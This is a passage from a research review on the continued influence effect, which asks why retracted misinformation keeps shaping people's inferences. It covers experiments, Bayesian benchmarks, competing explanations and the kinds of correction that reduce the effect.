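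Both teams looked for conditions that change the size of the effect. In Walter and Tukachinsky's data, corrections worked less well when the claim came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when time passed before the correction. They worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview, or came from the same source as the claim. Chan and colleagues found more remaining influence when people had thought of reasons the claim might be true. More detailed corrections were associated with a larger reduction in belief but also, to the researchers' surprise, with more remaining influence. Both results are possible because they come from different comparisons. When people believe a claim strongly, a correction can reduce their belief by a larger amount and still leave more of it in place.

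The same distinction is central to a recent dispute about science misinformation. Butler and colleagues criticised a meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín for combining the effect of corrections with the persistence of misinformation. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) argues that combining different tests is the purpose of meta-analysis, and notes that the original dataset kept the two effects separate. Butler and colleagues' concern about the pooled average is still reasonable, because if successful correction counts as positive and remaining influence as negative, the two can cancel out even when corrections removed most of the claim's effect.

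### Where the effect is weak or absent

In 1988, Wilkes and Leatherbarrow found that people could discard a retracted message if it was not central to the story. The continued influence effect is also inconsistent when the claim is about a person's character instead of the cause of an event. In a study by Ecker and Rodricks, people who read that a student had slapped his girlfriend, and then read a retraction, ended up with the same impression of him as people who had never read the accusation.

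Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he*, tested this further in three experiments with all three groups. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, most of them dull. In the first experiment, one statement was that John had an affair with his best friend's wife. A later one, that John and his own wife had met with a marriage therapist, made the affair more believable. Some participants then read, under the label "RETRACTION", that John did not have the affair. Everyone then rated how likeable John was and answered inference questions, such as whether he should be ashamed of himself.

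Retracted misdeeds still harmed people's impressions of John in one experiment, but not in the other two, which used different misdeeds. The same team had earlier found no effect in four experiments where people rated John repeatedly, and suspected the repeated ratings drew attention to the retraction. Moving the rating to the end evidently didn't produce the effect reliably. The label may have helped people discount the accusation, since Connor Desai and Reimers report that people were much more likely to mention the warehouse message later if it was labelled "Correction:". The experiments could also have missed a small effect. The first had about 100 people per group, and a comparison of two groups that size would miss a true difference of $d = 0.2$ about 70% of the time.

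Refuted accusations against politicians have more consistently continued to influence people. In *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) showed Americans mock social media posts about fictional candidates. Each participant saw some candidates with an accusation of misconduct and a refutation, some with an accusation alone, and some with neither. The researchers rotated the candidates between conditions so that no candidate's biography could explain the results.

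People rated candidates with refuted accusations lower than candidates nobody had accused, by $d = 0.56$ in the first experiment and 0.50 in the second. After 20 to 30 minutes the difference was 0.27 in both experiments, and it was still 0.27 two days later. People were also somewhat less likely to choose the accused candidates in a mock vote. The lower ratings persisted when people correctly recognised both the accusation and the refutation, so forgetting the refutation does not explain them.

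These values of $d$ are not directly comparable with those from the warehouse experiments. Cohen and colleagues compared each person's ratings across conditions and divided the average difference by the spread of those differences, which removes the variation between generous and harsh raters. Their design, with over 400 people in each experiment's main analysis, could also detect much smaller effects than Mickelberg and colleagues' could. In an earlier study by Thorson, refuted accusations harmed a candidate only among supporters of the other party. But Cohen and colleagues' posts contained few signs of party affiliation, so the effect does not require partisan hostility.

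### When relying on a retracted claim is a mistake

A reader who still gives the paint some credence may have a good reason, because retractions can be wrong too. Bayes' rule shows how much credence is justified. Let $C$ mean that there was paint in the closet, $\bar C$ that there was none, $E$ the report of paint, and $T$ the retraction. In the form of odds,

$$\frac{P(C \mid E,T)}{P(\bar C \mid E,T)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\bar C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \bar C)} \times \frac{P(T \mid C,E)}{P(T \mid \bar C,E)}.$$

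Suppose one such closet in ten contains paint, so the odds of paint start at 1 to 9. Investigators report paint in 72% of closets that have it and in 2% of those that don't. Their report multiplies the odds by 36, raising them to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. Suppose also investigators retract 60% of their false reports and 5% of their true ones. A retraction then divides the odds by 12, lowering them to 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%.

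A perfect reasoner would therefore go from 10% to 80% and back down to 25%. Their influence index would be $(25-10)/(80-10) = 0.21$, even though they made no error. To bring the probability back to 10%, the retraction would have to divide the odds by 36, so investigators could mistakenly retract only about 1.7% of true reports. If investigators made even fewer mistakes, the probability should fall below 10%, and a reader who stopped at 10% would be relying on the paint too much despite an index of 0.

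The benchmark also depends on the kind of retraction. If the investigator admits inventing the report, it is no longer evidence and the reader should return to 10%. If someone looked in the closet and found it empty, the reader should go below 10%. In Johnson and Seifert's experiment, the control group also read that the closet was empty, so it is a sensible benchmark. However, the corrected groups had somewhat more reason for doubt because they had read two contradictory messages, while the control group had read only one. Cohen and colleagues cite a study in which continued influence was notably larger among people who said they did not believe the retraction. For those people, at least part of the effect is disagreement with the retraction, which may or may not be reasonable.

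*Retractions*, by Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis, describes another way in which apparent continued influence can be rational. If an editor retracts only reports found to be false, each retraction is also a sign that someone has been checking, so the remaining reports become more credible. A reader who then believes a remaining report about the fire more firmly is reasoning soundly. Questions like "What could have caused the fumes?" can also make sensible answers look like continued influence, since people can reasonably mention a cause they think has a 25% chance of being right.

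### An experiment with a known right answer

Gonçalves and colleagues avoided these problems by using coloured balls. A computer picks a "truth ball", which is equally likely to be yellow or blue, and puts it in a box with two yellow and two blue "noise balls". Participants see the colours of balls that are drawn from the box and put back, and they estimate the probability that the truth ball is yellow. After two draws, they see either another draw or a check of an earlier one. The check reveals whether that draw was the truth ball, which ends the round, or a noise ball, which amounts to a retraction. Participants have no reason to doubt the retraction, and the computer picks which draw to check at random, so the choice carries no information about the truth ball's colour.

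Three of the five balls are yellow if the truth ball is yellow, and two are if it is blue. One yellow draw therefore raises the probability of a yellow truth ball from 50% to 60%, and a blue draw after it brings the probability back to 50%. If the participant then learns that the blue draw was noise, the answer should return to 60%, as if the blue draw had never happened. Another yellow draw would also bring it to 60%, so the retraction should change the answer exactly as much as a new draw of the opposite colour.

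This comparison works even if people are not perfect Bayesians. Gonçalves and colleagues prove that anyone who distorts the correct probabilities in a consistent way, for example by always staying too close to 50%, should still give the same answer in all three cases. If the answers differ, people must be treating retractions differently from other evidence.

The 366 participants in the main version changed their beliefs about 55% less after a retraction than after an equivalent new draw, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), and about 50% less measured in percentage points. After a retraction, their beliefs were still an average of 3.2 points from where they would have been without the retracted draw. A typical draw moved beliefs by 7.4 points, so the influence index is roughly 0.43, or 0.54 in log-odds. The leftover error is small in absolute terms because a single draw carries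 little information.

In the main version the earlier draws stayed on the screen, with the retracted one marked as noise, so forgetting cannot explain the result. The effect also appeared when participants gave their estimate only at the end of a round, so it does not depend on having committed to an earlier answer. Gonçalves and colleagues attribute the effect to the complexity of retractions, because learning that a draw was noise is useful only in combination with the draw's colour, while the colour of a new draw is evidence by itself. Participants took longer over retractions than over new draws and ended up further from the correct answer. They did better when the retraction concerned the most recent draw, because they could go back to their previous estimate.

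## Why retracted information keeps its influence on people

In the coloured-ball experiment, people underreacted to retractions that they could see on the screen and had no reason to doubt. With a news story, people may keep using a retracted claim for other reasons as well. They may never fully remove it from their understanding of the event. When they answer a question later, they may recall the claim without its retraction. They may remember the retraction but not believe it, or they may accept the retraction and still use the claim because it explains the event or because they want it to be true.

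These explanations are compatible, and several could apply to the same reader. Researchers mostly disagree about how much each one contributes.

### A gap in the account of the event

Wilkes and Leatherbarrow proposed the *model-updating* explanation along with their first experiments in 1988. People reading about an event build a *situation model*, a mental picture of what happened and why, which combines the text with their own inferences and feelings. A reader of the warehouse report adds the paint as the cause of the fumes, and may also infer that the owner was careless. After the retraction, the reader should remove the paint and reconsider whether the owner was careless. But this takes effort and leaves the fumes unexplained, which people find uncomfortable. Many readers therefore revise only part of the model, and later answer questions from a version that still includes the paint.

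If so, the error happens during reading, and facts that people learn after they have settled on an interpretation should make little difference. This explanation fits earlier findings that a claim has more influence when it is central to the cause of the event, and less when the retraction supplies another cause. But in those experiments, researchers only inferred what was in people's situation models. Hey et al. (2026) tried to measure the models in *The continued influence effect and situation models*.

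In one study, 435 participants read a report about a waterworks that shut down after dead fish appeared in a river. One named speaker claimed that a pharmaceutical company had dumped toxic waste. Another later said that there was no evidence of this and that the company's factory met all standards. After each statement, participants answered nine questions about the situation, including its health risks and legal consequences. They could answer these without mentioning the company, and raters scored how far each open answer agreed with the claim. After a 45-minute break of other tasks, including reading *The Great Gatsby*, participants rated six statements that measured the claim's continued influence, such as that the company should take responsibility.

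Each speaker was either a journalist who had reported accurately or a blogger who had spread false or misleading information. Half of the participants learned this just before reading each statement. The other half learned it only after reading the statement and answering the nine questions. If people answer from their situation models, credibility should affect only the first group's answers, because the second group built their models without knowing it. If people instead weigh whatever they recall at the final test, credibility should affect both groups' answers, because everyone knew it well before then.

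The speakers' credibility mattered only for people who learned it early. They agreed more with the claim if a journalist had made it (standardised coefficient 0.35) and less if a journalist had retracted it (−0.32). These coefficients work like correlations here. For people who learned it late, they were 0.03 and −0.05. These people initially agreed with the claim about as much as those who knew it came from a journalist, so they seem to have trusted an unknown speaker by default.

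Hey and colleagues regard this as strong support for model updating, and it is good evidence that people use a source's credibility mainly while they are interpreting a statement. The evidence that incomplete updating then causes continued influence is weaker. In the early groups, only about a quarter of the effect of the retractor's credibility (−0.08 of −0.32) passed through the situation model that people had after the retraction. About half of the effect of the first speaker's credibility (0.17 of 0.35) passed directly from the model people had before the retraction to their final answers. Hey and colleagues conclude that the old model remained accessible alongside the new one, which is close to the idea behind the rival explanation, that claim and retraction compete in memory.

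The late groups may also have ignored credibility because they forgot it, which Hey and colleagues consider unlikely but could not rule out. Answering nine questions before learning who was speaking may also have committed people to an interpretation. The main experiment had no group that never read the claim, so it can't show how large the continued influence was.

### Recalling the claim without its retraction

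According to the *retrieval* explanation, people store both the claim and the retraction in memory. A question about the fumes brings the paint to mind automatically, because it is familiar and closely related. Remembering the retraction takes a deliberate search, and when people don't search or the search fails, they answer that the paint caused the fumes. Anything that makes the claim more familiar or the retraction harder to recollect should therefore increase the claim's continued influence, and earlier experiments found both effects.

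People may keep relying on retracted information because the correction does not come to mind when they need it. The usual objection is that the influence persists even in people who remember the correction, as nearly all of Johnson and Seifert's students did. But those students reported the correction when asked about it, whereas the question about the fumes contained no reminder of it. They had not forgotten the correction, but they may not have thought of it when answering that question.

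A stronger version of the explanation, in which familiarity alone makes people believe the claim, has less empirical support. It implies that a correction that repeats the claim could strengthen belief in it, especially when people later struggle to remember the context. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* cites several failures to replicate this backfire effect.

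Sanderson, Farrell and Ecker (2022), in *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect*, used a move between rooms to test the retrieval explanation of continued influence against the model-updating explanation. Earlier research had found that people remember objects less well after walking into another room, apparently because they treat the new room as the start of a new event. If people read a claim in one room and its retraction in another, they should find it harder to recall the claim when they read the retraction, and so harder to combine the two. The model-updating explanation therefore predicts more continued influence when people change rooms.

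In the first experiment, 110 students read one of four reports. In one, an aeroplane's emergency landing was first attributed to the weather and later to a mechanical failure. Half of the students changed rooms between reading the claim and reading its retraction, and all answered the questions in a third room. On a scale from 0 to 10, reliance on the claim averaged 4.00 among students who had stayed and 3.57 among those who had moved. A separate online group that read no retraction averaged 6.50. Sanderson and colleagues calculated that the students' results were about three times as likely if changing rooms had no effect as if it had one.

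The second experiment used virtual reality to make the change of scene more obvious. Participants played a detective in a burgled living room, where they found evidence that the homeowner's son had large gambling debts. Emails later showed that he had been out of town. Half of the participants read the emails in the living room and half at a police station. Among the 100 people in the planned analysis, reliance was again higher in those who had stayed in the living room (4.24 against 3.43). The evidence for this difference was weak, and about a fifth of each group said they would charge the son.

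Sanderson and colleagues favour the retrieval explanation. Separating the claim from the retraction may have reduced interference between them. But people who read the retraction at the police station also went through only one change of scene before the questions, compared with two for those who read it in the living room, so they may have found the retraction easier to recall.

These results are modest evidence against model updating. Neither experiment measured whether people had combined the two messages, and readers may connect causally related messages regardless of which room they are in. Brain imaging is also inconclusive. In 2017, Gordon and colleagues found that retractions and other messages produced different activity in regions that help combine information while people read them, but found no difference while people answered questions. Their 2019 follow-up did not find the difference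 during reading and instead supported a retrieval explanation.

### Remembering the retraction but doubting it

Some people remember a retraction but do not believe it. *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 study of this by O'Rear and Radvansky. Participants read about a minibus accident in which the passengers were elderly, and later read that the passengers were not elderly. More than 40% of those who remembered the correction did not believe it. These participants used the retracted detail about as often as people who had never received a correction.

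If two in five people who remember a correction reject it, then the continued influence "despite memory of the correction" found in many other experiments may partly come from averaging people who accept the retraction and reason well with people who reject it and reason consistently from what they believe. To tell the two groups apart, experimenters have to ask participants whether they believe the retraction as well as whether they remember it.

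This *non-acceptance* explanation distinctively predicts that trust in the corrector matters a great deal, and that people who fully accept a retraction show little or no continued influence. In Hey and colleagues' early groups, people discounted the claim more when a journalist retracted it, which fits the first part of the prediction. Acceptance may also help people remember. In a 2017 study by Rich and colleagues, people who believed corrective feedback were more likely to give the correct answer a week later.

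Yet disbelief could itself be a result of continued influence. A reader may find the correction implausible because they still picture elderly passengers. O'Rear and Radvansky's comparison can't show whether the disbelief or the influence came first, because participants decided for themselves whether to believe the correction. An experimenter can vary the corrector's credibility, but can't randomly assign people to accept a correction. Doubt also can't explain the coloured-ball results. It therefore probably accounts for much of the influence in news stories, but people can underreact to a retraction without it.

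### Using a claim that one knows is withdrawn

The model-updating and retrieval explanations both treat continued influence as a failure of memory, while a newer group of theories treats it as a choice. When a person has to explain the fumes, the paint would explain them, and the retraction offers no other cause. The person may know that the claim about the paint was retracted and still consider it the best available answer.

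*To be continued* describes six experiments on this idea, with 1,446 participants. People often relied on misinformation even when they recognised it as misleading, and those who used it knowingly relied on it more overall. When asked why, they mentioned that it was relevant and explained the event. After a debriefing, reliance fell most among those who had identified the information as misleading. This pattern held when the experimenters warned people about misinformation in advance and when they varied the credibility of the sources.

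The debriefing result is hard to explain by memory alone. If people relied on the claim because their situation model still contained it, or because they could not recall the retraction, those who recognised it as misleading would have no reason to improve more than others. Their greater improvement makes sense if they had been using the claim knowingly, because they could then simply stop.

The paper's theory, called Dynamic Inference Optimization, describes a trade-off between saving mental effort and reducing uncertainty. It expresses uncertainty as *entropy*, a standard measure of how evenly belief is spread over the possibilities:

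$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Suppose a reader considers four possible causes of the fire and gives the paint a probability of 85% and the other three 5% each. The entropy is about 0.85 bits. If the reader rules out the paint and considers the other three equally likely, the entropy rises to 1.58 bits. Accepting the retraction makes the reader more uncertain, and finding a better explanation would take work. The reader can avoid both by continuing to believe that the paint caused the fire. If relying on that belief then turns out badly, the reader may accept more uncertainty for a while and work to revise their beliefs.

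This resembles the gap in the model-updating explanation, where people have not managed to revise their understanding. In the reasoning explanation, however, they could answer without the claim but prefer not to, so a change in their goals should be enough to reduce its influence. Willmot, writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Hamby and colleagues that fits this prediction. People generally preferred a complete account of an event to an accurate one with a missing cause, but they could overcome this preference when they recognised that accuracy would help them later.

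Participants in the six experiments may instead have treated the inference questions as an exercise about the story and used whatever information it provided. A debriefing tells participants what the experimenter was looking for, and those who had noticed that the information was misleading would be best placed to act on that knowledge. Their stated reasons are also weak evidence, because people often explain their answers after the fact. Paying participants for accurate answers would help distinguish reliance on the claim from going along with the task.

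People may also keep relying on a claim because they welcome it, even if it isn't useful to them, as when it confirms what they already think of a politician. Walter and Tukachinsky's finding that corrections worked better when they fitted the audience's worldview is consistent with this. But people also have more reason to believe a correction that fits their worldview, so the finding equally supports the explanation that retracted claims keep their influence because people don't accept the correction. There is little sign that people forget unwelcome corrections faster. Swire-Thompson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with a stake in a false claim were no more likely than others to return to it over time. If motives matter, they probably matter most when people decide whether to accept the correction.

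### Losing track of a doubtful source

The role of source memory is clearest when people have a reason to distrust a claim from the start. During the Second World War, the United States Army showed its soldiers films about the war. In a 1949 analysis of the films' effects, Carl Hovland and colleagues found that some opinions had moved further towards the films' position after a delay than immediately after viewing. They proposed that viewers first dismissed a film because they distrusted its makers, and later remembered its message but not its source. They called the delayed change the *sleeper effect*.

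Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, tested this by attributing the same articles to different sources. Yale students read four articles on topics such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. The submarine article ended with the name of either Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of students had rated trustworthy, or *Pravda*, which 1% had rated trustworthy. The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later, and 61 of them attended all three sessions.

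Immediately after reading, students were more persuaded by articles from trustworthy sources. The share of cases in which they had moved towards the article's position exceeded the share in which they had moved away by 23.0 percentage points for trustworthy sources and 6.6 points for untrustworthy ones. But students learned about as many facts from both, answering 84.0% and 81.5% of the factual questions correctly. Four weeks later, the source's credibility no longer made a difference to persuasion, according to Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*.

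Psychologists distinguish a *relative* sleeper effect, in which the gap in persuasion between trusted and distrusted sources shrinks, from an *absolute* one, in which people who distrusted the source become more persuaded than they were at first. The absolute effect is better evidence that distrust has worn off, because the gap can also shrink when people forget what the trusted source said. But the absolute effect was very hard to replicate. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, ran 16 experiments to find out when it occurs. They proposed that the message and the reason for distrust act like two messages that have opposite effects and fade at different rates.

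For example, suppose an article raises agreement by 10 points, and learning that it came from *Pravda* lowers agreement by 10. If the article's effect shrinks by 10% a week and the effect of the source by 50%, the net change after $t$ weeks is

$$10 \times 0.9^t - 10 \times 0.5^t.$$

The net change starts at 0, reaches 4.0 after one week and about 6.0 after three, then falls slowly as people forget the article too. If both effects faded at the same rate, the net change would stay at 0.

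An article can regain much of its persuasive force over time only if its arguments were strong and the reason for distrusting it initially suppressed much of their effect. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled the available studies and found that persuasion grew over time when the arguments and the reason for distrust both had a strong effect at first. It also grew more when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when they learned the reason for distrust *after* the message. Presumably people who know about the source in advance read the arguments more sceptically, so there is less persuasion to recover later.

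The order also matters for Hey and colleagues' experiment. They included the 45-minute break because people who learned late that a speaker was a blogger might have discounted the claim only briefly, until they stopped connecting it with the blogger. For this to happen, the reason for discounting the claim only has to become less accessible in memory, even if people haven't completely forgotten the source (Albarracín, 2017).

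A retraction gives people a reason to discount a message, but they can lose track of that reason and still remember the message. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* makes this argument about warning labels on false news stories. A reader may remember a story after its connection with the warning has weakened, for example when a friend shares the story without the label.

### Forgetting the correction

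Swire-Thompson and colleagues measured how often people return to a false belief because they have forgotten its correction. They asked 612 Americans to rate 16 false claims and 16 facts from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). One of the false claims was that mercury in vaccines can cause harm. About two thirds of participants then read whether each statement was true or false, with an explanation and a reputable source. They rated the statements again immediately and a month later. Both times, they also reported whether they remembered the researchers presenting each statement as true or false.

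The researchers calculated how much of the correction's effect wore off. If $p$ is a person's average belief in the false claims before the corrections, $i$ immediately afterwards and $d$ after a month, the index of *belief regression* is

$$b = \frac{d - i}{p - i}.$$

Somebody who goes from 7 to 2 and then back up to 4 has an index of $(4-2)/(7-2) = 0.4$. For 78% of people the index was between 0 and 1, so the correction had partly worn off.

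People who still believed a false claim after the correction either remembered being told it was false but disagreed, or had forgotten what they were told. The table shows each group as a share of all ratings of false claims. The share for unsure participants is the total minus the other two groups.

| Believed the claim and remembered it as | Immediately | After a month |
|---|---|---|
| False | 7.0% | 6.2% |
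| Unsure | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| True | 4.1% | 15.6% |
| Total who believed the claim | 11.7% | 27.4% |

Immediately after the corrections, most of the remaining belief came from people who disagreed with the correction. A month later, disagreement was no more common, and the whole increase in belief came from people who were unsure or misremembered being told the claim was true. In 78% of the cases where people later remembered a claim as true, they had correctly labelled it false in the first test, so they had usually noticed the correction. They remembered the claim but not its correct status, which is much like a source error.

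Across people, memory after a month correlated at 0.58 with the index of belief regression. Both measures contain random error, so even a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of only about 0.72. Dividing 0.58 by 0.72 gives 0.81, and squaring that gives the researchers' main estimate, that memory explains 66% of the variation in belief regression.

That estimate probably overstates the effect of forgetting. Someone who no longer remembers the correction has to guess, and may reason, "I believe this, so they probably told me it was true." Such guesses would make memory and belief agree even if something other than forgetting had brought the belief back. Swire-Thompson and colleagues varied whether people answered the memory or the belief questions first and found no difference, but people can draw on their beliefs in either order. Separating memory from guessing, as multinomial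 models of source monitoring do, would give a better estimate.

People also drifted back towards their old views of true statements. When the researchers compared statements on which people had started out about equally far from the correct answer, the index was 0.37 for facts and 0.49 for false claims, and the difference was not reliable. Much of the return to false beliefs may therefore happen because people forget what they learned in the experiment, rather than because misinformation is especially persistent.

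### Predictions that separate the explanations

The month-long study suggests that doubt is the main reason people still believe a claim right after it is corrected, and that forgetting becomes the main reason later. Most experiments on news stories test people within an hour, so they probably understate the role of forgetting.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it works alone. Giving people a replacement cause should help under all of them, though for different reasons, so finding that it helps does little to show which explanation is right. Varying the delay, or telling people about the corrector's credibility only after they have read the retraction, is a better test.

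| Explanation | Longer delay | Person remembers the retraction | Retraction supplies another cause | Person trusts the corrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed model updating | Little change, because the error occurs during reading | Influence can persist | Large reduction, because it fills the gap | Less influence, if they know whom to trust when they read the retraction |
| Selective retrieval | More influence, if the retraction fades faster than the claim | Little influence, if it comes to mind while they answer | Less influence, if the new cause comes to mind more easily | Less influence, even if they learn about the corrector later |
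| Non-acceptance | Little change, unless their reasons for trust or doubt fade | Influence persists in those who do not believe it | Less influence, if it makes the retraction more convincing | Large reduction |
| Reasoning and motivation | Little change while the claim stays useful or welcome | Influence persists, sometimes knowingly | Large reduction for a useful claim, less for a welcome one | Small reduction, because they may use the claim even if they accept the retraction |

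## Which corrections work in people

A replacement cause is the only remedy that every explanation of continued influence predicts will help. Psychologists have tested at least six others. Most of the experiments have people read short fictional reports and question them in the same session, so they show much more about which corrections work at first than about how long the benefit lasts.

### Giving another explanation

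A correction can withdraw the old cause and supply a new one, for example by reporting that arsonists started the warehouse fire. The new cause fills the gap that a retraction alone leaves in the explanation, and gives people something else to recall later. In 1994, Johnson and Seifert found that this eliminated the influence of the retracted claim about paint. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* describes complete elimination as the exception, because in many later experiments people relied on the retracted claim less but still mentioned it.

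In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested replacement causes while tracking readers' eyes with a camera. Their 74 students read 12 news stories, each split into two short articles. In one story, the first article blamed a bushfire on arson. One version of the second article left this uncorrected, and another reported that lightning had started the fire. A third version repeated the arson report, said that the authorities had ruled it out, and then reported the lightning. After every four stories, the students answered questions, some of which required inferences, such as whether it would be lawful to punish someone for the fire.

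| | No correction | New cause only | Old claim restated, then new cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the old claim in inferences (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Named the old cause when asked what happened | 73% | 53% | 65% |
| Named the new cause | n/a | 65% | 77% |
| Mentioned that the account had changed | n/a | 32% | 53% |

The new cause alone reduced reliance from 0.70 to 0.55. The study had no group that never read about arson, so it's unclear how much of the 0.55 is continued influence. One question asked whether the government should spend more on preventing arson, and many people would agree regardless of what caused this fire.

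*Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* recommends a new explanation that accounts for as much as the old one and is about as complex. The main limit of this remedy is that there is often no credible alternative to offer outside the laboratory, a problem Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues (2022) point out in *Vaccination against misinformation*. An investigator who knows only that the closet was empty can't honestly name another cause. Even a good explanation does not prevent forgetting, and the explained corrections in Swire-Thompson and colleagues' study lost roughly half of their effect on false beliefs within a month.

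### Restating the false claim

For years, experts advised against repeating a false claim when correcting it. Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues (2012) warned in their influential review, *Misinformation and Its Correction*, that repetition makes a myth more familiar, and recommended emphasising the facts instead. This worry became known as the *familiarity backfire* hypothesis. It holds that a correction that restates the claim could work at first, but that people who forget the correction while the claim still feels familiar could end up believing the claim more than they did before.

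Wong and colleagues found the opposite. Students who saw a restatement of the arson claim named arson more often than those who read only about the lightning, but they relied on it less in their inferences and were more likely to mention that the account had changed. The proposed mechanism is that seeing the old and new claims together makes people notice the conflict, so they store the claim along with its correction.

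The eye movements fit this account but add little support. Students read the second article faster when it restated the old claim (219 words a minute versus 210). Wong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the correction was easier to take in. A simpler explanation is that part of the article repeated what the students had just read. They spent no less time on the sentences about the new cause.

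The comparison is also confounded, because only the version with the reminder said outright that the authorities had ruled out arson. The benefit might therefore come from the explicit denial and not from the repetition. An earlier experiment makes it less likely that the denial explains the whole benefit. In 2017, Ecker and colleagues found that corrections that fully restated the false claim worked better than corrections with only a partial reminder.

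Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, tested whether the benefit lasts. They showed 720 Americans true and false headlines, including a false one that Virginia receives the most federal money of any state (California does). Some corrections repeated the false detail with a label, some gave only the true detail, and some gave the false detail followed by the true one. People rated each headline's accuracy before the corrections, immediately afterwards, and again either a week or a month later.

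At first, the two correction formats that repeated the false detail reduced belief more than the format that gave only the true detail, by a $d$ of at least 0.40. Belief then rose again in all three formats. After both a week and a month, it was lowest for headlines corrected with both details, by a $d$ of about 0.2 over the next best format. People saw those corrections for 16 seconds instead of 8, which may explain some of the advantage. In all three formats, belief still remained lower than for uncorrected false headlines.

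Wahlheim and colleagues found some cases of backfire. When people did not confidently recognise that a headline had been corrected, they sometimes ended up believing it more than they had at the start. But this happened most consistently with corrections that gave only the true detail and never repeated the false one. The comparison may also reflect a selection effect, since people who believe a headline may infer that it was never corrected.

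Together with the failed replications, these results are strong evidence that corrections don't generally backfire. Repeating a claim in a correction probably makes it more familiar, but it also helps people remember that the claim was false, and this second effect usually seems larger. *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase eyewitness suggestibility* suggests that timing may explain the earlier reports of backfire. In the studies that found no backfire, people read the claim first and its correction only after a delay. Restating the claim in a correction is therefore safest when the audience has already heard the claim.

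### Repeating the correction

Repeating a correction might help if a claim is influential because people have heard it often. Buczel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that varied how many times people read a claim and its retraction. Repeating the retraction reduced the claim's influence on people who had read the claim several times, but did not eliminate it. Several retractions worked no better than one for people who had read the claim once.

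So repeating a retraction seems to compensate for people having learned the claim especially well. If they learned it less well, any influence that remains after one retraction must have another cause, such as an unexplained event or doubt about the retraction, and repetition does little about either. Repetition could be more useful weeks later. In Swire-Thompson and colleagues' month-long study, people returned to false beliefs mostly when they had forgotten the correction, and a reminder would address that. Testing this prediction would require spacing the retractions over time.

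### Explaining how the error arose

A plain correction such as "There was no paint" leaves readers wondering why anyone mentioned paint. Listeners normally assume that speakers have a reason for what they say, so a correction might be more convincing if it explained the original report. Bush, Johnson and Seifert (1994) tested two such explanations in *The Implications of Corrections*. In one, an expected delivery of paint and gas cylinders had not arrived, and in the other, the closet had contained coffee and soda cans. Both explain the mistaken report but not the fire, and they worked only marginally better than a plain correction.

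In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) made the explanation more prominent and presented the warehouse story to 365 Americans as a series of tweets. One group read no correction, one read a plain correction, one read a correction that attributed the claim to an honest mistake, and one read a correction that attributed it to a lie. The uncorrected group blamed the paint and gas 2.9 times as often as the plain correction group, 3.3 times as often as the mistake group, and 2.8 times as often as the lie group. The data are compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm from explaining the error, but show no sign of a large effect.

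A second experiment, with 158 people, repeated the comparison and added a story about a van crash initially blamed on a drunk driver. Again the three corrections did not reliably differ, but the plain correction worked far better for the van crash than for the warehouse fire. Readers who saw no correction blamed the drink 19 times as often as readers who saw the plain one (95% interval 8 to 42), while the ratio for the warehouse fire was 2.8. The researchers had matched the two stories in structure and length, and could not explain the difference. Perhaps readers find it easier to think of other reasons for a crash. The choice of story mattered much more than whether the correction explained the error, so results from the warehouse fire alone may not generalise.

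An explanation might fail because it has two effects that cancel out. Learning that a source lied gives people more reason to reject the claim, but it also reminds them that people in the story lie, and that the person issuing the correction might be lying too. Both experiments tested people right after reading, so they don't show whether an explanation makes a correction easier to remember later.

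### A corrector whom people trust

A trusted corrector should help people who remember a retraction but doubt it. The evidence is mixed on what kind of trust matters. Buczel and colleagues cite work by Guillory and Geraci in which retractions worked when they came from someone with honest motives, and the person's access to the facts made no difference.

Buczel and colleagues separated a corrector's knowledge from their apparent honesty in an experiment with 137 Polish participants. In a story about a footballer accused of doping, the denial came from one of three people. The player's manager would know the truth but has a motive to hide it, a popular sports commentator seems honest but has no inside knowledge, and the director of an anti-doping committee has both qualities. Participants answered five open inference questions about each story. Without further instruction, all three kinds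 of corrector reduced reliance on the accusation, and none worked reliably better than another.

In Hey and colleagues' experiment, a credible corrector reduced reliance on the claim 45 minutes later, but only among readers who knew the corrector's record before the retraction. A trusted corrector helped about as much whether the original claim came from a trusted journalist or a discredited blogger. The practical advice is to establish the corrector's credentials before the retraction, because readers may not think about them otherwise.

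### Warnings and inoculation

Warning readers in advance can also make them pay attention. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) found that people relied less on a retracted claim if they read a specific warning describing the continued influence effect before the report. A general reminder that the media do not always check facts helped less. Combining the specific warning with a replacement cause worked better than either alone, but some influence remained. The warning presumably makes people more careful about what they accept while reading, or leads them to search their memory for a retraction before they answer. There is little evidence on how long this vigilance lasts.

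A warning can also come after the misinformation. In *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* (2026), eyewitnesses endorsed fewer false details on a recognition test if researchers first warned them that other people's reports might be inaccurate. Yet Hey and colleagues cite work suggesting that late warnings do not reduce continued influence. The difference makes sense because a witness can fall back on their own memory of the event, while someone who only read about the warehouse fire cannot.

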